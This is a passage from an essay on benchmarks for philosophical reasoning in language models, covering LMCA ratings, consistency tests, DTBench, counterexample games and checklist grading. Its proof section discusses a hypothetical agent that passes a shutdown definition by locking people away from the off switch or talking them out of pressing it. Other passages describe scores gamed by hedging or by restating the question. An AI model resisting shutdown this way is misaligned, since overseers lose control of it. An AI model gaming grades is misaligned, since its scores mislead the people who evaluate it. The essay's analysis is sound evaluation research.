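| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Opus 4 nearly identified the problem. It wrote that the first premise describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, a wrong verdict reached with little reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

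The experts' ratings aren't perfect either. Two experts gave critique 1 a correctness of 0, although it correctly describes the argument as valid. Nguyen gave it a strength of 0.10 and a correctness of 0, a combination that the rubric doesn't allow. Full marks for critique 3 may also be slightly generous. A defender could reply that the second premise alone doesn't imply what anyone should do, since it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. But correcting for all this wouldn't bring critique 1 close to 0.9.

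### Turning ratings into a score

The 2025 paper has two ways of comparing a model's ratings with an expert's, and on both of them lower is better. The weighted pairwise ranking error uses only the overall scores, and it only compares critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert rates critique i above critique j, with scores rᵢ and rⱼ, and the model's scores are mᵢ and mⱼ. The loss for the pair is

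0, if mᵢ > mⱼ

(rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2, if mᵢ = mⱼ

rᵢ − rⱼ, if mᵢ < mⱼ

If the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses the order loses only 0.02, and a model that rates the two equally loses 0.01. The small penalty makes sense because a gap of 0.02 may well be noise. The losses are averaged over all pairs for a position, then over positions.

This measure can miss a very bad rating. Emery Cooper gave critique 3 an overall score of 1.00 and critique 1 a score of 0.00, but Opus 4 gave critique 1 a 0.9. If Opus 4 had given critique 3 a 0.95, its loss on the pair would be 0 because it would have the order right. If it had given critique 3 a 0.85 instead, its loss would be the full 1.00, even though its rating of critique 1 is equally wrong in both cases.

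The second measure, the custom weighted loss, does take account of how far off each rating is. Write Δ for the absolute difference between the expert's rating and the model's. The loss on a critique is

0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity, because an expert who can't tell what a critique is saying can't rate most of its other qualities reliably either. For critique 1, the difference between Opus 4 and Emery Cooper is 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, with no difference on the rest. The loss is

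0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73

Opus 4's average loss across 933 critiques was 0.242, where the largest possible loss is 1. An error like this matters a lot if somebody wants to use the model to pick out excellent critiques from new ones, since the model's 0.9 then has to mean roughly the same as an expert's.

A more familiar choice would have been the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences. The trouble is that it favours models that hedge. Suppose the experts only ever give 0 or 1, and a model can tell which it should be 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, it is off by 1 a fifth of the time, and its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the error is

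0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Hedging can improve a model's score without improving its understanding, and less accurate models gain more from it. If a model is right 60% of the time, answering 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1 reduces its squared error from 0.40 to 0.24, which is hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. In 2025, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error on LMCA than a judge who gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a bit over 0.3.

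With absolute differences, hedging doesn't help in this example, because answering 0.2 and 0.8 would raise the 80% model's average error from 0.20 to 0.32. But absolute differences still depend on how high a model's ratings are overall. Because most critiques in the set are weak, a model that rates every critique 0.3 will usually beat one that rates every critique 0.6, even though neither distinguishes strong critiques from weak ones.

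This may explain why the paper's two measures sometimes rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than GPT-5 nano, with a ranking error of 0.118 compared to 0.152, but it did clearly worse on the custom loss, at 0.375 compared to 0.312. Gemini may have been too generous or too harsh throughout. Cooper and colleagues say they aren't sure which measure is best, and suggest that for some purposes one should first adjust each model's ratings so that their spread is similar to that of the experts' ratings.

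### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o scored 0.146 and random guessing 0.173. The 95% margins of error were around 0.02, so the order of the top few means little. Ranking error counts each misranked pair by the gap between the expert's scores, so it isn't the percentage of pairs a model got wrong. Guessing gets half of the pairs wrong, so 0.173 should be about half of the average gap, and getting every pair wrong would score about 0.35. GPT-5's error was about 23% of that, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 also had the lowest custom loss of the models, at 0.211, though other experts came closer to Emery Cooper's ratings.

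Newer models mostly beat older ones from the same company on LMCA, and larger models mostly beat smaller ones. This could have turned out otherwise, because developers might have trained stronger models harder to please users, and safety training might have made them less willing to question accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do all the time. We would expect these results if LMCA measures how well models judge philosophy, but also if it mostly measures general ability, in which case we can learn little from it about philosophy in particular.

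Extended thinking made little difference in 2025. Of the ten pairs of models that Cooper and colleagues compared with and without it, six did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, and the largest change was 0.015. However, they prompted every model to think step by step, so even those without extended thinking could reason in writing before giving a score. The comparison therefore shows that special training in long reasoning added little to ordinary written reasoning, not that reasoning is useless for judging arguments.

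*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 study that also trained a model on the experts' ratings, compared how well models rated arguments with and without reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned and 0.065 when it didn't. For Qwen 3.6-27B the figures were 0.100 and 0.108. The test was small, so the differences may partly be noise. It also averaged several attempts at each rating, so Opus 4.8's 0.050 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080 from the year before, but the best models had probably still improved.

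The August 2026 index now uses the correlation with the experts' average ratings instead of either loss, so higher is better. The models also ran at their maximum reasoning effort, as Epoch AI notes, unlike those given the basic prompt in 2025. According to Cooper and colleagues, the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling of 85 as of 10 August 2026.

Claude Opus 5 led the overall index with 73.6, plus or minus 2.1. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points between them. LMCA must therefore have contributed at least 33.6 points, which means Opus 5 scored at least 56 on it. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling in about August 2027.

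### Style and thin coverage

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by recognising the style of a critique, and this risk applies to all of these results. Hiding the source from raters doesn't remove the risk. Raters often recognise a model's prose anyway, and some may also mark it down without realising it.

An untrained model doesn't necessarily exploit this, and may even be misled in the other direction. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B, before training it on the ratings, on critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave the 58 model-written critiques an average of 0.72, and rated 29% of them at least 0.9. It gave the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62, and rated 10% at least 0.9. Perhaps Qwen overrates fluent, confident prose. But model graders helped choose the model-written critiques in LMCA, partly from those they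 had rated highly, so the set may contain many bad critiques of the kind that models overrate. The researchers think this selection was fairly weak, but can't rule out that it explains the gap.

The other problem is that few positions have both good and bad critiques. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one critique, so they had no pairs to compare and didn't count toward the ranking error. Many others had only bad critiques, and ordering two bad critiques correctly matters little. The published ranking used 856 pairs from 255 positions, or just over three pairs per position.

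The correlation in the 2026 index avoids this problem because it uses every argument, including any that is the only one against its position. But it also rewards a model for giving higher ratings to the critiques of one position than to those of another when they are better on the whole. A model might do this from style alone, for example if the team wrote most of the critiques of one text and models wrote most of the critiques of the other.

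## The case for testing only what can be checked

When experts rate arguments, as they do for LMCA, the result still depends on their judgment. Another approach is to test abilities that sound reasoning requires, using questions with definite answers, instead of scoring soundness itself. People can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent, whether it knows what a theory implies, and whether it notices a step that doesn't follow, even though nobody can show that it has the right view of utilitarianism. A model that keeps failing such tests isn't reasoning well, but it's less clear how much we learn when a model passes.

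### Consistency

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to A, and in a separate conversation assigns 50% to A and B both being true. At least one answer must be wrong, because A is true whenever A and B are both true. We can tell this without knowing anything about A, even if A is as contested as the claim that insects are conscious.

The model would have done better to answer 40% both times. Count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the squared errors of the two answers:

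| What is true | Error of 0.3 and 0.5 | Error of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A and B are both true | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The consistent answers are closer to the truth in every case, so inconsistency is a fault even where nobody knows the truth.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests for this kind of fault. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 constraints on conceptual questions, of 18 types. Each constraint links a model's answers to several questions about probabilities or preferences. Separate instances of the model can answer these questions, so that it can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. After an automated check, the researchers reviewed some of the constraints themselves and approved 567. Only these count towards their index.

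Constraints are worth checking by hand because some depend on a philosophical claim. Oesterheld's *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* gives an example from Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the rest of the situation, and it is usually taken to imply that one should take only the closed box. A model should therefore be at least as confident that one should take only the closed box as it is in the theory. But a model that doubted the implication could break this rule without being confused.

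Oesterheld hopes that consistency can serve as a training signal as well as a test. People who disagree about a conceptual question often agree on how the answers to related questions should fit together, and a program can check many such relations with little compute.

Unfortunately, it's easy to be consistent without thinking. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to every question. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and 0.5 + 0.5 does. The addition rule holds as well:

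P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5

The trick fails when there are three options and exactly one must be true. For instance, consequences may be all that matters in ethics, one of several things that matter, or irrelevant. The model gives each option a probability of 0.5, so the probabilities add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

A model could also pass every test of this kind with a more elaborate trick, which is to choose one complete story about the world, however absurd, and give probability 1 to everything that is true in the story and 0 to everything else. Its answers would obey all the laws of probability. To keep this up across separate conversations, it would have to know which claims follow from which, which is a real part of reasoning, but it wouldn't have to weigh any arguments.

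Real models probably don't do this, so consistency might still correlate with good judgment in practice. To test this, Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded copies of LMCA critiques and measured how much a model's rating changed with the wording. He divided that change by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset, because otherwise a model that gives everything the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

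Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with the ranking error on LMCA, or 0.19 if one extremely inconsistent model is included. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent. Oesterheld also tested GPT-5 nano with 116 combinations of prompt and randomness setting, to see whether those that made it more consistent also made it a better judge. The correlation was 0.24, so consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in its error. Both measures were noisy, which weakens any correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. With a similar number of prompts for Claude Haiku 3, he found almost no correlation.

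*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It finds no strong correlation between inconsistent behaviour and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Good reasoning requires consistency, but this result suggests that measuring consistency is a poor substitute for measuring how well a model reasons.

### Right answers in a contested field

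Philosophers who disagree about a theory can still agree on what it implies. DTBench relies on this agreement in decision theory. Its questions cover situations where one agent's decision gives information about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked them all.

The following question tests the same skill as DTBench, though it isn't taken from it. You and a copy of you each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you get one point each, and if you both defect, you get nothing. If only one of you cooperates, the cooperator loses a point and the defector gains two. Whichever option you choose, the copy has a 70% chance of choosing the same. Does evidential decision theory recommend cooperating? Does causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes?

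The causal theory recommends defecting, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. For the evidential theory, let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. The expected points are

cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

defect: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

Cooperating is better only if p is above 0.75. At 0.70, cooperating yields 0.4 points and defecting yields 0.6, so neither theory recommends cooperating. A model that has merely read that evidential decision theorists cooperate with their copies would get this wrong.

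DTBench has 407 capability questions, which have agreed answers. It also has 130 attitude questions about what the model would do, which have no agreed answers. Epoch AI reports only the capability score. Random guessing gets 40% on the capability questions, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% in August 2026.

Tests of reasoning should not score attitudes, even those more common among capable models. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports a finding from DTBench's predecessor, a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. Models that scored better on the paper's capability questions, or on general tests, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This doesn't show that taking one box is a sign of good reasoning, because the better models may have learned a different attitude from their training.

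A training experiment shows that this can happen. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the language model Kimi K2.6 played games like the one above against copies of itself. The training rewarded each answer by the points it would score against the model's other answers, so defecting always scored higher. After training, 24 of its answers to DTBench's attitude questions changed from the evidential answer to the causal one, and only 2 changed the other way. Nobody had given Kimi a new argument for causal decision theory, yet a score that included attitudes would have changed along with the training incentives.

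Some attitude questions don't measure attitude alone. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper quotes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn Alice when it notices that her program will produce an agent that behaves more as causal decision theory prescribes. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a model could also give it because of its views on what assistants owe their users.

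### Counterexamples

Counterexamples to a definition may seem as easy to check as the implications of a theory. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had models attack and repair definitions of 20 concepts. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One instance of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the two steps repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts in 1,200 rounds, and the researchers alternated at random between three other models in another 6,000.

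A valid counterexample shows that a definition includes something it should exclude, or excludes something it should include. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from early rounds. On average, they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same cases. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual rater, Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

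The raters didn't agree very well with each other either. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of human raters and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. The raters did share some sense of which counterexamples were good, but they agreed too little for their ratings to serve as an answer key.

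Some cases were clear. One definition called a game an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Another definition required a neighbour to live close by, and everyone rejected the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. In the country, two miles may well count as close.

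Other cases depended on contested intuitions. Opus classified children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, and four of the five raters disagreed. Some disagreements came from the definition itself. One proposed counterexample to defining "accusing" as "saying that someone did something wrong" was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought it was an accusation that the definition already covered, and one found the definition ambiguous. A test designer could keep only the cases on which all raters agree, but would then learn little from the score about how models handle difficult cases.

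The repairs barely improved the definitions. Over 50 rounds with the three alternating models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus, which graded the definitions, rated them slightly more accurate after the first two rounds and no better after that. The share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%, but if the definitions had become hard to fault, their accuracy should have kept rising. Instead, the models increasingly patched special cases, despite instructions not to merely list exceptions. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds.

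### Reconstructing an argument

A test designer can avoid disputes about intuitions by asking only what someone else's argument is. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A model extracted arguments from the articles, and about two thirds of them passed expert review. The model being tested is given either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and has to supply the other.

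One argument is about a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
2. It isn't irrational to refuse the machine.
3. So pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value.

A model can reconstruct this whether or not it would use the machine. Kierans and colleagues want to separate what a model values from whether it can reason with moral principles, much as DTBench separates attitude from capability.

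They scored answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but a model can score this low even when it finds the right conclusion. If it lists four conclusions and one of them is the reference conclusion, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning and found that models often lost points this way. Models also split conclusions of the form "X and Y are wrong" into two correct halves, and the model grader sometimes gave them 0 because neither half matched the whole.

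Follow-up experiments on five models confirmed that format mattered a lot. Telling Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score for finding premises from 0.510 to 0.662. Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format. Those scores exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the researchers chose each model's best format after seeing the results. When they gave all five the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Format therefore explains a good part of the original result, but probably not all of it.

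In another experiment, the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises. Most models found the conclusion about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these famous arguments. If so, the test partly measures memory. The test also has no human baseline, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

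### Planted errors

Planting an error in an argument makes it harder to succeed from memory, because the familiar version is no longer the right answer. For example, we can change the argument about the machine:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
2. Pleasure and pain aren't all that matters.
3. So it isn't irrational to refuse the machine.

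This doesn't follow, since refusing might be irrational for some other reason. A logician can confirm the error whatever she thinks about pleasure. But if the planted error is a premise that philosophers disagree about, she can't confirm in the same way that it's false, so the method works best for errors of logic and misreadings of a text.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of flawed reasoning, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, but not philosophy. Models made some of the errors without being asked to. For others, the researchers had GPT-4 corrupt a correct solution, and people then checked the result. In the science dataset, experts rewrote most of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtler.

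Recchia and colleagues asked each model whether a solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at saying whether there was a flaw, but much worse at identifying it. Grading only the verdict would not have shown this difference. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and already matched or beat the human baselines on most of the datasets, so current models would presumably do better.

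Bad arguments for true conclusions were especially hard to critique. In the programming dataset, people and models read arguments about whether a program worked. Human programmers identified the reference flaw 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for bad reasons, partly because the main flaw was less clear. This matters for philosophy, where readers often meet weak arguments for conclusions they already accept. The altered argument about the machine is an example for anyone who would refuse to use it.

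### Formal proof

The strictest check available is a machine-checked proof. The author writes the definitions, the assumptions and every step in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. A model can't skip the hardest step by calling it a "standard argument", as some models did in proofs that human referees graded.

Some work in theoretical alignment consists of theorems, so a proof checker could in principle grade that part. If a model claims to have proved that a certain kind of agent will always let people switch it off, the checker can determine whether the claim follows from the model's definitions and assumptions, but not whether the definitions capture what people care about. Suppose the model defines an agent as "controllable" if it does nothing after somebody presses its off switch, and proves that its design is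 controllable. An agent that locks the door so that nobody can reach the switch also meets this definition, and a proof checker such as Lean would accept a correct proof about it without any warning.

Somebody has to think of the locked door to find the fault, which is the same work as finding a counterexample to a definition of friendship. The researcher could add a condition against interfering with the switch, but then she has to say what counts as interference, including whether the agent interferes if it persuades people that they don't want to press the switch. She also has to check the assumptions, because if they contradict each other, every statement follows from them and the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

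Disagreements in philosophy are usually about premises. A hedonist can accept that the original argument about the machine is valid, but argue in reverse that because only pleasure and pain matter, it would be irrational to refuse the machine. Lean would accept both arguments once somebody had formalised them, even though the conclusion of each contradicts a premise of the other.

Formalising arguments may still help philosophers, because it forces them to state every premise. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system for doing philosophy with AI that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. Their prototype uses Lean to check formalised arguments. It also records an explicit claim about how each argument's premises support its conclusion, and this claim can have its own objections. Clay asks philosophers to help work out when the system's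 philosophy would count as a success, which Lean can't determine.

### Is the checkable part the easy part?

These tests may leave out what makes philosophy hard. A model could know what every decision theory implies without knowing which considerations should decide between them. Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on, so we would expect scores on these tests to rise first, whether or not the rest of the model's reasoning improves.

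The scores give this worry some support. Fable 5 has almost no room to improve on DTBench, while the best models are still well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that the best models also score above 95% on existing tests of logical consistency.

But a test with checkable answers can still be hard. The best models are well below the ceiling on ACCoRD too, even though it only requires their answers to be consistent with each other. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that the four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, often chose the safer of two bets and then put a higher value on the riskier one, even at their highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same inconsistency in people in the 1970s.

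Defenders of checkable tests can also reply that a test can be useful without covering the hard part, because failing it can be more informative than passing. Suppose half of all models reason well about conceptual questions, and that 95% of the good reasoners and 60% of the poor ones pass a certain test. A model that passes then has a 61% chance of being a good reasoner, up from 50%, while a model that fails has only an 11% chance.

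This seems right to me for ruling models out, but it does little to help choose between the models that pass. It also stops working if developers train on the test until poor reasoners pass as often as good ones. DTBench scores probably no longer separate the best models, whatever the reason those scores are high, but ACCoRD scores still do.

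## The case for scoring against a written checklist

Tests of consistency and logic leave out most of what makes an essay good. But a reader can settle many smaller questions about an essay almost as easily as checking an answer against a key. Two philosophers might score the same essay on euthanasia 5 and 9 out of 10, yet agree that it distinguishes killing from letting die and never mentions the patient's family. Supporters of checklists want to build the score from these smaller judgments. Experts think hard about the question once, when they write the list, and a cheap model can then mark thousands of responses. Anyone who doubts a score can look up which items the response missed.

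A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are answered yes or no. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, says that the grader answers "whether" rather than "how much". Graders who use LMCA's rubric answer "how much".

### From criteria to a score

The best-known checklist is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed criteria written by physicians. Chen and colleagues count 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

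Experts write a separate list of criteria for each task and give each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A grader, usually a model, then marks each criterion as met or unmet. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the response met and divides by the highest possible total, so tasks with long and short lists count equally.

Suppose the task is an essay on whether the pleasure machine refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. An expert might write this list:

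| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that hedonism is about what is valuable, not what people want | +3 | met | unmet |
| Explains why refusing the machine seems to count against hedonism | +3 | met | met |
| Considers that people may refuse because they fear change | +2 | met | unmet |
| States a clear conclusion | +2 | met | met |
| Claims that refusing the machine proves pleasure has no value | −2 | met | unmet |

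The highest possible total is 10. The scores are

A: (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 10 = 80%

B: (3 + 2) / 10 = 50%

The grader didn't need a view on hedonism to work this out. But suppose most of Essay B argues that people's aversion to such a machine is no evidence against hedonism, because evolution would have made them averse to it whether or not hedonism is true, and suppose the expert hadn't thought of this argument. If the argument works, it answers the whole objection, and many philosophers would prefer B to A, which covers the standard points and draws an absurd conclusion from them. If the expert had given the absurd conclusion a weight of −5, the essays would have tied at 50%.

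### Marking moral dilemmas

The largest test of this kind close to philosophy is *MoReBench* (2025), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system must act on its own. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, each weighted from −3 to +3. A second expert then revised each list. The instructions asked for criteria that most good responses would meet, whichever action they recommend.

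To check the marking, two experts separately judged whether responses from three models met each criterion in 100 of the dilemmas. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, which is high and well above what the judges in Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game reached on a very different task. This supports the claim that experts can agree on particular items, which is half of the case for checklists. It doesn't show that the same experts would have disagreed about an overall score. It also doesn't show that they would agree on what belongs on the list, because the second expert edited a draft instead of writing her own.

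Marking against a checklist is cheap, but writing the checklist takes a lot of human work. In the test against the experts' marks, the model grader that *MoReBench* used, GPT-oss-120b, cost $1.91, while GPT-5 cost $156.12 and scored only about one point higher on F1. Chen and colleagues report that one benchmark of research reports took more than 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,600 criteria, or over an hour each.

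In October 2025, *MoReBench* scored the written reasoning that 14 models produce before they answer. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logical process, such as explaining why one consideration outweighs another. These figures aren't fully comparable. A response satisfies a negative criterion by not doing something, so an empty response would satisfy every such criterion. If most of the criteria about harm are negative, as in the sample list that *MoReBench* prints, a high score on them is easy to get.

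### Coverage and force

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families that *MoReBench* compared. The smallest scored highest in three families and the middle one in two. The suggested explanation is that small models write out steps that large models take without writing them down.

*MoReBench* therefore has a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides by the average length in characters. On this score, the largest model leads in four of the five families. But the correction is crude. A model that scores 20% with an average of 500 characters ends up with 40%, ahead of a model that scores 60% with an average of 2,000 characters and ends up with 30%. For closed models, the text is usually a generated summary of the thinking, so its length may be weak evidence of how the model reasoned.

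*MoReBench* also finds almost no correlation between its scores and those on tests of mathematics, code or general knowledge, and concludes that these abilities don't predict moral reasoning. That may be true, but we would also expect a weak correlation if the scores partly measure how much a model writes down.

In a better check, experts wrote weak, middling and strong arguments of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, and *MoReBench* reports that the three levels scored significantly differently. But the instructions told the experts that a strong argument analyses "all relevant ethical considerations" and a weak one ignores important considerations. The experiment therefore confirms that the checklist measures coverage, which was not in doubt. A fairer test would have included a short argument that makes one decisive point.

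In the other half of this experiment, a second group of experts wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, so the checklists don't seem to favour one side much. With only 30 dilemmas, the comparison could have missed a true gap of up to about 0.09, but even that would be small next to philosophers' disagreements about such cases. Even arguments written to be strong scored far below 1.

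The sample list helps explain why. In the dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas can collect valuable medical data only if it continues to the summit, but Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The list has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points. Three of them, worth 3 points each, concern the conflict between research and safety, so a response can collect 9 points for roughly one idea. But the list omits two considerations, either of which might settle the matter for a sensible reader. The team could return next season, whereas Alex's death would be permanent, and Alex, who is already confused, may be unable to judge the risk.

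Defenders can reply that experts will notice such gaps and add criteria, but a longer list, like a longer answer key, still misses new arguments. The list could include an item for "a strong point not listed here", but the grader would still have to judge how strong the point is.

Little evidence exists on how well checklist scores match experts' overall judgments, and it is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, where checklist scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for comparing responses in pairs. But Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 medical answers that practitioners had approved and made an altered version of each. Model graders of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a checklist, and small models improved the most.

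These results may be compatible, because spotting a deliberately altered answer is easier than ranking several competent ones. Chen and colleagues argue that checklists are much better at separating poor work from acceptable work than good work from excellent. If this carries over to philosophy, a checklist could screen out bad essays but would be a poor way to find the best one.

### Features buried in detail

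A model can also earn points by repeating the question. The Himalayan scenario states that turning back would endanger the team's funding and its members' reputations, that Alex is the most reliable climber, and that a colleague wants to continue. The sample list awards 9 points for mentioning these facts and another 3 for summarising the dilemma, so more than a quarter of the positive points are for restating the question.

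In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Almost all used scenarios in which the author had already picked out what matters morally, and only one gave models a raw stream of information. All but one scored verdicts, and fewer than half asked for any justification. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that tests should assess the quality of reasoning and whether a judgment is reasonable, since reasonable people can disagree about the verdict.

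In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested grading without a checklist. They divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. Then 590 members of the public compared two anonymous responses at a time and said which was better on each skill.

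In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 scenarios from published studies. On every skill, every model did at least as well as the lay people. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished everyday stories, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove morally loaded language. The relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts, while the other three showed no significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, with its estimated chance of beating a lay response on this skill dropping from 53% to 41%. Neither the lay people nor any of the models did notably better or worse than the rest at giving reasons and reaching a judgment.

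Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, which seems a little strong for a change of this size. Several things also changed at once. For instance, the models may have seen the published scenarios in training but could not have seen the new ones. Humans had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses but took each model's first. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It is still a good reason to distrust a high score for "identifying considerations" on scenarios that list the considerations.

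Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than lay people on any skill. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the public can't recognise when it does. The assessors' agreement was modest. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority on a comparison, but random guessing would have given a little over 60%, since a majority is always at least half.

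### Weights and vague criteria

An expert who sets weights has to decide how much each consideration matters, and moral theories differ on that. The Himalayan list gives 2 points for mentioning the lost funding and 2 for mentioning the damaged reputations, so a philosopher who thinks neither matters at all when weighed against a life still has to mention both to get full marks. The list also deducts 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. Someone who believes that a leader may never risk a companion's life for data would lose those points by stating that belief.

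Supporters of checklists can reasonably reply that the weights are written down, so a critic can change them and recalculate the scores, which nobody can do with the weights in an expert's head. *MoReBench* also told reviewers to delete criteria that assume claims many moral philosophers reject. Another 150 dilemmas have checklists that are each written for one of five moral theories, so a model has to reason as, say, a Kantian or a utilitarian. Models averaged 66% on the Kantian lists and 57% on those for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people, but the gap may only reflect a difference in how hard the lists are.

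The weights may matter less than expected when a score covers many tasks. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels showing the grader how important each criterion was, the model they trained with that grader scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. But one weight can decide the order of a single pair of essays, as we saw with A and B.

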